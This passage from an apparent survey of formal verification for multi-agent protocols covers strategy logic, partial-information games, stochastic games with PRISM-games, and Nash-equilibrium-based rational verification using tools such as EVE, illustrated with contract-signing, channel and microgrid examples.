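- Each participant's rules must achieve its own goal in every run in which the other two achieve theirs.
- If all three follow their rules, all three goals must hold.

The resulting protocols are free of attacks, meaning that no group can achieve all its members' goals while causing a participant who follows the rules to fail. Without the second requirement, Alice could satisfy the first by never sending her signature, which would prevent Bob from achieving his goal.

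The same two requirements make a third party necessary. Without one, Alice must at some point decide whether to sign before Bob does. If she signs, Bob can stop after achieving his goal but before she achieves hers, which violates the first requirement. If she doesn't sign, neither gets a signature, which violates the second. This argument covers every protocol without a third party, whereas a model checker could only show that particular ones fail.

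Chatterjee and Raman report that the Kremer–Markowitch protocol is a solution. Its third party acts only on the first request it receives and always replies to both participants. The ASW protocol isn't a solution. The contract-signing protocol of Garay and colleagues is fair, but it isn't a solution either because it doesn't meet the third party's goal. Chatterjee and Raman say a designer could weaken this goal to permit unequal treatment. They also construct a new protocol in which both Alice and Bob can abort.

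The computation takes time quadratic in the size of the model for these goals. Abuse-freeness is not among them, so a designer has to add it separately with private contract signatures.

### One strategy for several goals

Fairness alone doesn't make a protocol useful, since a protocol in which nobody sends anything is also fair. It should also be effective, meaning that Alice and Bob can complete the exchange if both want to:

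⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩F (sigA ∧ sigB).

Melissen shows that a protocol can satisfy both this formula and the fairness formula without giving a participant any strategy that is both fair and effective. Suppose Alice may either stop immediately or send her signature and wait for Bob's. The protocol counts as effective because she can sign and Bob can reply. It counts as fair because she can avoid any unfair outcome by stopping. But if she signs, Bob can keep her signature and send nothing. The formulas allow this because each ⟨⟨…⟩⟩ can be satisfied by a different strategy.

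Strategy logic, which Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman proposed, solves this problem by giving strategies names. Let fairA and fairB be the fairness goals for Alice and Bob, let x and x′ be strategies for Alice, and let y and y′ be strategies for Bob. A good exchange protocol must satisfy

∃x ∃y [∀y′ fairA(x, y′) ∧ ∀x′ fairB(x′, y) ∧ done(x, y)],

where "done" means that both get their signatures. The same x now has to protect Alice against every strategy of Bob's and complete the exchange with y. In Melissen's example, no such x exists.

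Melissen proved that ATL* can't express this combination when players have partial information. Strategy logic can also express many other conditions, including that a choice of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The known methods for checking strategy logic in general take time that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, but a fragment that includes formulas like the one above can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the game.

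### Strategies that depend on hidden information

The standard semantics of ATL assumes that every player sees the whole state, including the other players' private information. This is unrealistic for a communication protocol, because players who already knew everything would not need to send messages.

Melissen constructed a protocol in which this assumption hides an obvious flaw. Alice gives the third party proof that she sent a message, and Bob gives it a receipt and a secret bit. The third party passes Alice's proof to Bob. It then asks Alice for a bit and gives her the receipt only if her bit matches Bob's. The protocol satisfies the fairness formula, since Alice has a strategy to get the receipt, which is to send the same bit as Bob. But she can't follow this strategy, because she doesn't know Bob's bit.

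The order in which messages arrive can have the same effect. In another of Melissen's examples, the third party ignores Alice's request if it arrives before a message from Bob, and she must repeat it. But if her request arrives after Bob's message, repeating it makes her lose the receipt, and she can't observe which message came first.

Under partial information, a strategy must be uniform, meaning that a player makes the same move after any two histories that look the same to that player. For ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩φ to be true, Alice must have a uniform strategy that achieves φ from every state she can't distinguish from the current one, so that she can know it will work.

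Uniform strategies also affect how one should formulate fairness. The usual formula requires that Bob have no strategy for reaching an unfair state. With full information and turn-based moves, this means that Alice has a strategy for avoiding such states. With partial information it may happen that neither has a strategy, as in matching pennies. Melissen therefore requires a strategy for Alice directly:

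⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬(sigA ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F sigB).

For a single player with partial information, we can turn the game into one with full information by tracking the player's belief, the set of states consistent with what the player has seen. Suppose the third party in Melissen's protocol also answers questions about Bob's bit. The game has four states: Bob's bit is 0, Bob's bit is 1, Alice has won by getting the receipt, and Alice has lost. At first she can't tell whether the bit is 0 or 1, so her belief is {0, 1}.

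| Belief | Send 0 | Send 1 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | {won} or {lost} | {won} or {lost} | {0} or {1} |
| {0} | {won} | {lost} | {0} |
| {1} | {lost} | {won} | {1} |

To compute an entry, we apply the move to every state in the belief and group the resulting states by what Alice then observes. If there are several groups, the opponent chooses one. An ordinary attractor computation can now solve the game. It starts with {won}, adds {0} and {1}, where Alice knows which bit to send, and then adds {0, 1}, where she can ask. Without the last column, {0, 1} is never added, because the opponent can choose {lost} after either bit.

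Every winning strategy on beliefs gives a uniform strategy in the original game, because Alice always knows her own belief. The disadvantage is that n states can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 beliefs, though only five of the 15 possible beliefs occur in this example.

### Several players with memory

Belief sets are not enough for a coalition whose members see different things, because each member would also have to consider what the others believe, what they believe about its own beliefs, and so on. If players have memory, no algorithm can decide every ATL formula for such coalitions. The original work on ATL stated this result, citing an unpublished argument by Mihalis Yannakakis, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves it formally by simulating Turing machines.

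Such simulations check two players' answers against each other. Suppose Alice and Carol form a coalition but can't see each other's signals. The environment sends each some number of ticks, then asks for a configuration of a Turing machine (its memory contents, internal state and head position). A player who received no ticks must give the starting configuration. If both received the same number of ticks, their answers must be identical. If one received exactly one more tick than the other, her answer must follow from the other's by one step of the machine.

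Neither player in the coalition knows how many ticks the other has received, so each must always give the machine's true configuration after n steps, where n is the number of ticks that player has received. If the specification also forbids configurations in which the machine has halted, the coalition can win exactly when the machine never halts. Whether the coalition can win is therefore undecidable, even though the game has only finitely many states.

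Some restrictions make the problem decidable again. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove this in "Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall" for games with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. Alice and Carol can't be ordered this way, because each receives ticks that the other can't see.

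Another restriction is that all moves are public. In *Strategic Reasoning for BitML Smart Contracts*, Bellomarini, Favorito and Galano translate a large part of BitML, a language for Bitcoin contracts, into games that meet this restriction, so ATL* model checking remains decidable even though players have partial information and memory. One application is to check liquidity, which means that money can't get stuck in a contract forever.

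General-purpose tools usually avoid the problem by solving a different one. MOCHA assumes full information. MCMAS, a model checker developed at Imperial College London, describes each player by its own local state, and its specifications can refer to what players know. Researchers have used it on authentication protocols and on the dining cryptographers protocol, which lets a group find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning who. According to Melissen, an older version of MCMAS included an attempt to check ATL* under partial information, but its developers abandoned the attempt because of conceptual and computational problems.

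Another common solution is to consider only memoryless strategies, which depend solely on what a player currently observes. A finite game has finitely many of them, so a tool can in principle try them all. But players may need memory to win. Suppose the third party's answer in the bit example is visible for only one round, and Alice can send her bit only after that round. By then she observes the same thing as before she asked, so with a memoryless strategy she must make the same move in both situations, and she either asks forever or guesses without asking.

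The two simplifications can still give bounds for a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ in which φ contains no further coalitions. If A can't enforce φ with full information, it can't do so with less. If A can enforce φ with memoryless uniform strategies, it can also do so with memory. The question remains open only when neither condition holds.

These bounds don't apply to the fairness formula, because it contains one coalition operator inside another and both are under negations. Melissen points out that the protocols Kremer and Raskin found to be fair may therefore be unfair when Alice has partial information. The attack on ASW certified mail doesn't depend on how much Alice can see, because Bob needs no hidden information to carry it out and Alice couldn't get his signature even if she saw everything.

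## Adversaries combined with chance

The ATL formulas of the previous section are true or false depending on whether a coalition can force an outcome, but many protocols need a quantitative analysis. If a channel loses each message with probability 0.01, nobody can guarantee that a message arrives by a deadline, but a sender with time for two attempts succeeds with probability 0.9999. A model that treats the channel as an opponent misses this probability because it lets the channel lose every message. In a stochastic game, the designer assigns probabilities to such events and leaves only the remaining choices to an adversary. The analysis then determines what probability or expected cost a coalition can guarantee against all other players.

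### The value of a turn-based game

In each state of a turn-based stochastic game, one player chooses an action, and chance then selects the next state. Let p(s, a, t) be the probability that action a leads from s to t. For a coalition C that wants to reach a set T, the value v(s) is the highest probability of reaching T from s that C can guarantee. It is 1 for the states in T. If a member of C owns a state s outside T, the value satisfies the Bellman equation

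v(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σₜ p(s, a, t)·v(t),

and if an opponent owns s, the equation has a minimum instead. Value iteration starts with 1 in T and 0 elsewhere and applies the right-hand side again and again. After k steps, it has computed the probability that C can guarantee of reaching T within k moves.

In the buffer game with capacity 2 and d = 1, the environment could overflow the buffer from every position. In a variant with chance, the environment chooses only whether each round is busy or quiet. In a busy round, a burst of two messages arrives with probability 0.1, and otherwise none arrive. In a quiet round, no messages arrive. The program then removes a message if there is one. A burst into an empty buffer therefore leaves one message, and a second burst in the next round overflows the buffer. If no burst arrives in that round, the program empties the buffer.

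Let xₖ and yₖ be the highest probabilities of an overflow within k rounds that the environment can guarantee, starting with 0 and 1 messages respectively. Its best choice is always a busy round, so

xₖ₊₁ = 0.1·yₖ + 0.9·xₖ and yₖ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.9·xₖ.

| Rounds | From an empty buffer | With one message left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.1171 |

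Expected costs satisfy similar equations, with the cost of the current step added on the right. If X and Y are the expected numbers of rounds before an overflow, then X = 1 + 0.1·Y + 0.9·X and Y = 1 + 0.9·X, which gives X = 110 and Y = 100. The same calculation gives 1,020 rounds with room for 3 messages and 9,220 with room for 4. A designer can use these figures to choose a capacity.

### When value iteration may stop

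Value iteration usually approaches the value without ever reaching it, so a tool needs a rule for stopping. The obvious rule, stopping when a step hardly changes the numbers, can leave a large error. If the buffer calculation stops as soon as every change is below 0.01, it ends after three rounds and gives 0.019 as the probability that the environment can ever cause an overflow, when the true probability is 1. A threshold of one millionth is better but still leaves an error of about 0.0001, because the remaining error here is about a hundred times the latest change.

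A sound method also computes an upper bound, starting from 1 in every state where the coalition might still succeed, and stops when the two bounds are close. For the buffer, the upper bound stays at 1, and the lower bound passes 0.99 after about 500 rounds.

However, the upper bound can get stuck. Suppose an attacker can either wait or make a single attempt that succeeds with probability 0.3. The Bellman equation is v = max(v, 0.3). Every number from 0.3 to 1 satisfies it, so an upper bound that starts at 1 never falls, even though the true value is 0.3. The solution is to lower the bound to the value of the best exit from the loop, because waiting forever achieves nothing.

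Parity objectives make this harder because staying in a loop may win or lose. A state that leads only back to itself satisfies v = v whether its priority is even or odd. Iteration from below gives it 0 and iteration from above gives it 1, but the correct value is 1 if the priority is even and 0 if it is odd. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) gave the first algorithm with converging bounds for these games. The algorithm repeatedly computes the regions in which one player wins with probability 1, using only the moves that the current bounds suggest. It then adjusts the bounds on the assumption that the other player will leave such a region if possible. Earlier algorithms used strategy improvement and spent much of their running time computing best replies. The paper proves that the new algorithm's bounds converge, but it illustrates the method with an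 example instead of measuring its speed.

Lu and colleagues' polynomial-time method for simple stochastic games is far too slow to run, so tools still rely on value iteration, even though it takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

### Simultaneous moves

In a concurrent stochastic game, the players choose their actions at the same time, and the probabilities of the next state depend on the combination of actions. A player may then have to randomise, as in matching pennies, because an opponent who could predict the choice would exploit it.

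Consider a sender with one urgent message and a jammer with enough battery for one burst of noise. In each round, the sender transmits or waits, and the jammer jams or waits. If the sender transmits during the burst, the message is lost. If the jammer uses its burst while the sender waits, nothing can stop the message, so this counts as a success. If both wait, the game continues. The sender's chances of success are as follows, where v is the value of the next round.

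| | Jammer jams | Jammer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Sender transmits | 0 | 1 |
| Sender waits | 1 | v |

The Bellman equation for a concurrent game sets the value of a state equal to the value of such a matrix when both players may randomise, which a linear program can compute. Here the sender should transmit with a probability q that makes both columns equally good, so 1 − q = q + (1 − q)·v, which gives a value of 1/(2 − v). Starting from v = 0, value iteration produces 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. With k rounds left, the sender transmits with probability 1/(k + 1) and succeeds with probability k/(k + 1).

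If the sender transmits with probability ε in every round, the jammer can hit the message with probability at most ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the value without a time limit is 1. No strategy achieves this value, because the sender would have to transmit at some point without ever risking a collision, which is impossible.

Larger games can require probabilities so much smaller that the number of digits needed to write them grows exponentially with the size of the game. A near-optimal strategy written out in full is then too long to serve as a certificate. Researchers had already found a shorter notation, similar to floating-point numbers, but checking a strategy in that notation seemed to require solving another hard problem.

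*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* removes this obstacle. It proves that deciding whether the value is above or below a threshold is in both NP and coNP, provided the value isn't within a small margin of the threshold. The result covers reachability and long-run averages. Comparing the value exactly with a threshold is apparently harder. The paper shows that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number, which has no known efficient algorithm.

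### rPATL and PRISM-games

*Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, introduced the logic rPATL, which adds probabilities and rewards to ATL. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] means that coalition C has a strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least q, whatever the other players do. The operator R sets a similar bound on the expected total of a reward or cost. Replacing the bound with "max=?" or "min=?" gives the best value that C can guarantee. The last two examples below, about three robots on a grid, come from *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017).

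| Property | In words |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨env⟩⟩Pmax=?[F≤3 overflow] | What probability of an overflow within three rounds can the environment guarantee? (0.019) |
| ⟨⟨env⟩⟩Rmin=?[F overflow], with a cost of 1 per round | How soon can the environment cause an overflow on average? (110 rounds) |
| ⟨⟨robot₁⟩⟩P≥0.75[¬hazard₁ U≤10 goal₁] | Robot 1 can reach its goal within 10 steps, without entering a hazard first, with probability at least 0.75 |
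| ⟨⟨robot₁⟩⟩P<0.01[F ¬⟨⟨robot₃⟩⟩P≥0.95[G ¬hazard₃]] | Robot 1 can keep below 0.01 the probability of ever reaching a state from which robot 3 can't avoid hazards with probability at least 0.95 |

For R, the user must also choose the value of a run that never reaches the target, which can be infinity, zero, or the total collected along the way. Infinity is suitable for measuring the time until an algorithm finishes, and the total collected is suitable for measuring energy use.

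Assigning a payoff of zero to runs that fail can make memory necessary. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a player collects 1 unit per round and can either cash in or continue, but each decision to continue carries a 10% risk of losing everything. The best memoryless strategy is to cash in with probability 1/9 in each round, which gives an expected payoff of about 2.8 units. A player who counts rounds and cashes in on the ninth has an expected payoff of 9·0.9⁸, or about 3.9 units.

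PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, checks these properties and can export the optimal strategy. The user writes each component as a set of commands with conditions and probabilities, and assigns the commands to players. To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, the tool merges the members of C into one player and everyone else into another, so the running time depends on the number of states and hardly at all on the number of players. Chen and colleagues used the simple stopping rule described above. In their models, each further digit in the threshold added roughly the same number of iterations, but this does not guarantee accuracy for other models.

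The first versions of PRISM-games supported only turn-based games in which the other players oppose the coalition. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended the method to two coalitions with different goals. *PRISM-games 3.0*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, presented the version of the tool that supports concurrent games, equilibria and real-time models. For example, a user can model three senders on a shared radio channel, where one sender's goal is to deliver its packet by a deadline and the other two form a coalition to deliver theirs. The tool looks for a Nash equilibrium that maximises the sum of the two sides' probabilities of meeting their goals. Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, explains that the computation is exact for a fixed number of steps and otherwise approximates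 the result by value iteration.

### Households that ignore the price

The best-known result from the tool concerns a protocol that Hanno Hildmann and Fabrice Saffre proposed in 2011 to reduce peaks in demand on local electricity networks. In each time step, a distribution manager contacts one household at random. The household may have a task to run, such as a washing machine load, with a probability that follows a daily demand curve. The cost of each running task per step equals the number of tasks running at that time, so the total cost grows with the square of that number.

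A household with a new task starts it if the cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise starts it only with an agreed probability. Hildmann and Saffre measured a household's benefit as the work done per unit of cost. In their simulations, the protocol reduced peaks and total cost as long as every household followed it.

Chen and colleagues made each household a player. Their model, detailed in PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management*, covers three days of 16 steps each, with tasks that last 1 to 4 steps. When the limit is 1.5, a household may start a task freely only if no other task is running. In the model for three households, a contacted household without a running task has a new one with a probability that ranges from 0.27 at the quietest time of day to 0.91 at the busiest.

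They first computed the benefit when every household follows the protocol, using the starting probability that is best for the group. Simaitis reports that this probability is 1 for two households, which therefore have no reason to wait, and 0.6 for six or seven.

| Households | Best starting probability above the limit | States | Seconds to check one property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5,302 | 0.3 |
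| 3 | 0.8 | 33,528 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 178,272 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 743,904 | 70 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2,384,369 | 232 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6,241,312 | 750 |

They then allowed a coalition to ignore the limit while the others followed the protocol. A single household or a small coalition could guarantee its members a higher expected benefit than any larger coalition could. Suppose one household is running a task when a second gets a new one. If the second household holds back, it gets no benefit from its task. If it starts, it gets a benefit of 1/2 per step, while the first household's benefit falls from 1 to 1/2. Simulations in which every household follows the rules can't reveal that a household can gain at its neighbour's expense by ignoring the limit.

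The fix was to let the manager cancel one task per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. Full cooperation now gave the highest benefit, and a household that deviated alone risked a considerably lower one.

This result depends on the assumption that the manager, being outside the coalition, cancels the tasks whose cancellation hurts the coalition most. The modified protocol does not require the manager to choose the task of a household that broke the rules. A real manager would need a way to identify such households, or it might cancel the tasks of those that had followed the protocol.

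### Other cases and the limits on size

Chen and colleagues also studied sensors that must agree on the best of several targets, with the faulty sensors as opponents. The more sensors the coalition controlled, the faster it recovered from a state in which all of them preferred the worst target. When it also had to recover using less than 0.5 millijoules, a single sensor did better than any larger coalition. But this limit counts only the coalition's own energy use, so a larger coalition has more activity counted against it.

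Kwiatkowska and colleagues survey several security applications, including the analysis of an attack on the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into addresses. The attacker tries to flood a victim's server with amplified traffic. Researchers modelled attack and defence as a stochastic game and used the tool to generate countermeasures. Another application concerned a system that tracks goods by radio tags. Researchers started with a tree that divides an attack into smaller steps and lists the possible defences against each, then translated it into a game between attacker and defender. The tool could compute the probability of a successful attack, its cost, and strategies that limit both.

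The model with seven households is the largest in the survey, at about 6 million states. The limit on model size is much lower when a coalition has several goals at once, because the tool has to compute a set of achievable combinations for each state instead of one number. A game modelling a self-driving car that had to balance reaching its destination, avoiding accidents and using good roads took 33 minutes, with only 1,527 states.

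### If the probabilities are wrong

Some probabilities are exact because the program makes the random choice itself. Others come from data, such as accident statistics for the car's roads or the failure rates of aircraft generators. Past frequencies are a poor guide to deliberate behaviour because an attacker can change it at any time. Giving such choices to a player is therefore safer than assigning them probabilities.

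Small errors in the data can have large effects. If the true probability of a burst in the buffer example is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the probability of an overflow within three rounds rises from 0.019 to 0.027, and the average time until an overflow falls from 110 rounds to 78. The changes are this large because an overflow takes two bursts. Computing the answer to six decimal places is of little use if the burst probability is uncertain in the second decimal place.

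Even a correct frequency can mislead if events are not independent. Suppose bursts still occur in 10% of busy rounds in the long run, but half of the bursts are followed by another. The average time until an overflow is then only 38 rounds.

Robust Markov decision processes address such uncertainty. An ordinary Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player. In the robust version, each action has a set of possible probability distributions, and an adversary picks one after seeing the action. If the probability of a burst lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the adversary chooses 0.12, and the guaranteed average is 78 rounds before an overflow. A wide range can make the result too pessimistic. The correlated bursts fit a range from 0.05 to 0.5, but the adversary may then use 0.5 in every round and cause an overflow after 6 rounds on average. Giving each state its own range is better.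 The content of the buffer already shows whether the last round brought a burst, so the designer can restrict the high probability to the state in which one message is left over.

These problems can be solved by turning them into ordinary stochastic games in which the adversary has one move for each corner of the set of distributions, but the number of corners can be exponential. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that avoids listing them. It fixes a strategy for the program, finds the worst distributions in polynomial time with a linear program that tracks how probability flows through the states, and then improves the strategy. The paper proves that the program and the adversary both have optimal strategies that need neither memory nor randomness, even for parity objectives. The method scaled much better than the translation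 on benchmarks in which actions have many possible outcomes, but the translation was faster on a grid puzzle with few outcomes per action. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) apply the same idea to games with simultaneous moves and have added it to a version of PRISM-games.

In a finite turn-based game, whether a coalition can reach its target with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If every round is busy, the buffer with capacity 2 will eventually overflow whether the probability of a burst is 0.1 or one in a million, but the expected time to overflow rises from 110 rounds to about a trillion.

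## Specifications that hold when every component pursues its own goal

A stochastic game still pits one coalition against everyone else. When the components of a system belong to different owners, this may be too pessimistic, because an owner who wants good service need not want the specification to fail. Rational verification instead gives each player i its own goal γᵢ and checks the specification φ only against the Nash equilibria. Abate and colleagues distinguish three questions:

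- Non-Emptiness: does the game have an equilibrium?
- E-Nash: does φ hold in some equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every equilibrium?

An algorithm for E-Nash also solves Non-Emptiness and A-Nash. Non-Emptiness is E-Nash for a formula that is always true, and A-Nash holds for φ exactly when E-Nash fails for ¬φ. In a game without equilibria, such as matching pennies, A-Nash holds for every φ, so a positive answer means little without a check of Non-Emptiness.

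### Two clients on one channel

Suppose two clients share a radio channel. In each round, both decide at the same time whether to transmit or wait, and a transmission succeeds only if the other client waits. Let s₁ and s₂ mean that client 1 or client 2, respectively, succeeds in the current round. Each client's goal is to succeed infinitely often, which is written G F s₁ for client 1 and G F s₂ for client 2. The specification φ = G F s₁ ∧ G F s₂ requires both goals to hold.

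Neither client can enforce its goal, since the other can block it by transmitting in every round. An adversarial analysis therefore rejects every program for either client. The equilibria give a more varied picture:

- If client 1 transmits in odd rounds and client 2 in even rounds, both achieve their goals and neither can gain by changing its strategy. This is an equilibrium that satisfies φ.
- If both transmit in every round, neither ever succeeds. A client that changes its strategy still never succeeds, because the other keeps transmitting. This is an equilibrium that violates φ.

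So the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

A run alone doesn't show whether it comes from an equilibrium. If both clients wait forever whatever happens, either could gain by starting to transmit. But suppose each client waits only until the other transmits, and from then on transmits in every round. The run is the same, with nobody ever transmitting, but it now comes from an equilibrium, because a client that transmitted first would succeed only once.

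### Winning strategies and equilibria

As in a game with opposite goals, a player with a winning strategy achieves its goal in every equilibrium. But a player may now achieve its goal in every equilibrium without having a winning strategy. For example, suppose we change the channel so that a client must wait one round after transmitting. Client 1 still has no winning strategy, because client 2 might transmit in exactly the same rounds, and then both would also pause together and neither would ever succeed.

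Yet client 1 achieves its goal in every equilibrium. Client 2's strategy is fixed in an equilibrium, so client 1 can choose a reply that transmits whenever client 2 is about to wait and the rule permits it. Client 2 has to wait at least once in any two consecutive rounds, and whenever it waits, client 1 either succeeds or has to pause because it succeeded in the round before. This reply gives client 1 infinitely many successes, so no equilibrium can leave it with only finitely many. The same holds for client 2, and taking turns is still an equilibrium. With the pause rule, φ therefore holds in every equilibrium, although neither client can enforce even its own goal.

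The two examples differ in whether the clients can punish each other. Let Pun_j be the set of states from which the other players have strategies that prevent player j's goal γⱼ whatever j does. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) uses these sets to characterise equilibria. If the goals are parity conditions, which do not depend on any finite beginning of a run, then a run is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player j whose goal fails on it, each deviation by j alone leads to a state in Pun_j.

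To prove one direction, suppose all players follow the run and, if a player j deviates, the others switch to their punishing strategies against j. Players whose goals hold have no reason to deviate. If j's goal fails, j can only deviate into Pun_j, where the others prevent its goal. For the other direction, suppose j's goal fails and some deviation by j leads to a state outside Pun_j. By the definition of Pun_j, for any strategies of the others, j has a reply from that state that achieves its goal. Player j would gain by deviating, so the run is not the outcome of an equilibrium.

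In the original channel, each client can punish the other from every state by transmitting forever. Every possible run is therefore the outcome of some equilibrium, so A-Nash gives the same answer as ordinary model checking. With the pause rule, neither client can punish the other from any state, so only runs that satisfy both goals are equilibrium outcomes.

### From punishments to an algorithm

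This characterisation reduces the search for equilibria to a series of zero-sum games. The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a tool by Gutierrez and colleagues, uses the following steps:

1. Translate every goal into a deterministic parity automaton and run the automata alongside the system. Each state then has one priority for each player.
2. For every player j, compute Pun_j by solving a parity game between j and a coalition of all the others.
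3. Choose a set W of players who are to achieve their goals. Delete the states where the others can't punish some player outside W, and the combinations of moves that let such a player escape punishment by deviating.
4. Search the remaining graph for a run that satisfies the goals of everyone in W and, for E-Nash, also φ. If there is none, try another W.

In the parity game for Pun_j, the coalition moves first in each round and j sees its moves before replying. This doesn't give j an unfair advantage, because a deviating player replies to fixed strategies and so can predict what the others will do.

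For the channel with the pause rule, step 3 deletes every state unless W contains both clients. For the original channel, step 3 deletes nothing, and the search finds a run that violates φ even when W is empty, so the answer to A-Nash is no.

With LTL goals, E-Nash and A-Nash are complete for doubly exponential time. They can't be easier than LTL synthesis, which is the special case of two players who take turns and have opposite goals. If the strategies are given as finite-state machines, checking whether they form an equilibrium is much easier and takes only polynomial memory. A tool can fix all but one of the strategies and use model checking to find out whether the remaining player could achieve its goal.

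Simpler goals also reduce the cost. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, studied GR(1) and mean-payoff goals.

| Goals of the players | Specification | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | complete for doubly exponential time |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| mean-payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
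| mean-payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The channel example is in the third row because both goals and φ are GR(1) formulas. The polynomial-time algorithms of November 2026 compute punishments for mean-payoff goals faster, but they don't remove the need to find one run that suits several players.

### What EVE can handle

The developers of EVE compared it with MCMAS and with PRALINE, another tool that computes Nash equilibria, on two models of distributed protocols. In the gossip protocol, servers that hold copies of the same data either serve clients or exchange updates, and each server wants to exchange updates infinitely often. In the replica control protocol, processes vote on which of them may access a shared data item. The table shows the time for E-Nash in seconds, with a two-hour limit.

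| Protocol | Players | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 81 | 3.5 | 548 | 3,258 |
| Gossip | 6 | 729 | 634 | over the limit | over the limit |
| Replica control | 5 | 112 | 2.7 | 1,547 | 6,591 |
| Replica control | 8 | 1,280 | 486 | over the limit | over the limit |

Part of EVE's advantage comes from how the test encoded E-Nash for the other tools. PRALINE and MCMAS do not solve E-Nash directly, so Gutierrez and colleagues reduced it to Non-Emptiness by adding two players, which makes the game larger. One controls a bit p and has the goal φ ∨ (p ↔ q), and the other controls a bit q and has the goal φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). If φ fails, the two are playing matching pennies and one of them can always gain by changing its bit, so every equilibrium of the enlarged game satisfies φ. For Non-Emptiness with four servers, which does not need the added players, PRALINE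 took 0.76 seconds and EVE 0.42.

Even EVE could handle only small systems. With seven servers it could no longer solve E-Nash within two hours, and with eight it took 78 minutes to determine whether an equilibrium existed. The gossip example also provides little evidence about the value of assuming rational players. One of the verified properties, that some server returns to serving clients infinitely often, holds in every run of the model because servers that exchange updates with each other go back to serving clients in the next step.

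In a more strategic example, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, must move in every step, and each want to reach the other's corner. E-Nash can determine whether some equilibrium gets both there without a collision. No such equilibrium exists in one 4 × 4 layout, where only one robot has two free cells to move back and forth between while the other passes. One does exist in another layout, where both robots have this space.

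EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS can give different answers about whether the same game has an equilibrium. In EVE, a strategy may depend on the other players' actions, while in PRALINE and MCMAS it depends only on the states the game has passed through. If deviations by two different players lead to the same state, the others can't tell from the states alone whom to punish. In one three-player game, EVE found an equilibrium and the other two tools found none. MCMAS also considers only memoryless strategies, and it missed an equilibrium in a related 12-state game that the other two found. A designer therefore needs to know what the real components can observe before choosing a tool.

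### Threats, spite and coalitions

Nash equilibrium permits threats that nobody would want to carry out. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2025) gives the example of Adélaïde and then Barthélémy deciding whether to sign a document. They each earn money only if both sign. If both plan never to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it relies on Barthélémy refusing to sign even after Adélaïde has signed, when refusing would cost him money.

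Several stronger definitions exclude equilibria of this kind or address other weaknesses:

- In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories in which somebody has deviated.
- In a secure equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, and none can harm another player without harming itself.
- In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can gain by deviating together.

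In the signing game, only the plan in which both sign is subgame-perfect. The plan in which neither ever signs is secure but not strong, because the two could gain by signing together.

The original channel game shows further differences between the definitions. The table compares three pairs of strategies. In "fixed turns", client 1 transmits in odd rounds and client 2 in even rounds, whatever happens. In "until success", each client transmits until it succeeds, waits one round, then repeats, with client 2 beginning in its waiting round.

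| Strategies | Satisfies φ | Nash | Subgame-perfect | Secure | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always transmit | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed turns | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Until success | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Fixed turns are not secure because client 2 could transmit in every round. It would still succeed in its own rounds, while client 1 would never succeed. The until-success strategies prevent this because a client gives the other a free round only after succeeding itself. But they are not subgame-perfect. If client 2 transmits out of turn once, both clients end up transmitting forever, although either could restore the alternation by waiting one round.

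Only the strong equilibria exclude the case in which both clients always transmit. Whether they guarantee φ depends on who must gain from a joint deviation, which, as Brice notes, the literature doesn't settle. Suppose client 1 always transmits and client 2 always waits. If they took turns instead, client 2 would gain and client 1 would lose nothing. If a joint deviation only has to benefit one member without harming the others, this pair of strategies is not a strong equilibrium, and φ holds in all strong equilibria. If every member has to gain, the pair is a strong equilibrium, and φ can fail.

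Brice combines the secure and strong definitions of equilibrium for protocols among participants who don't trust each other. In a strong secure equilibrium, no coalition can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members. Deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is PSPACE-complete for parity goals and EXPTIME-complete when a parity automaton specifies each goal.

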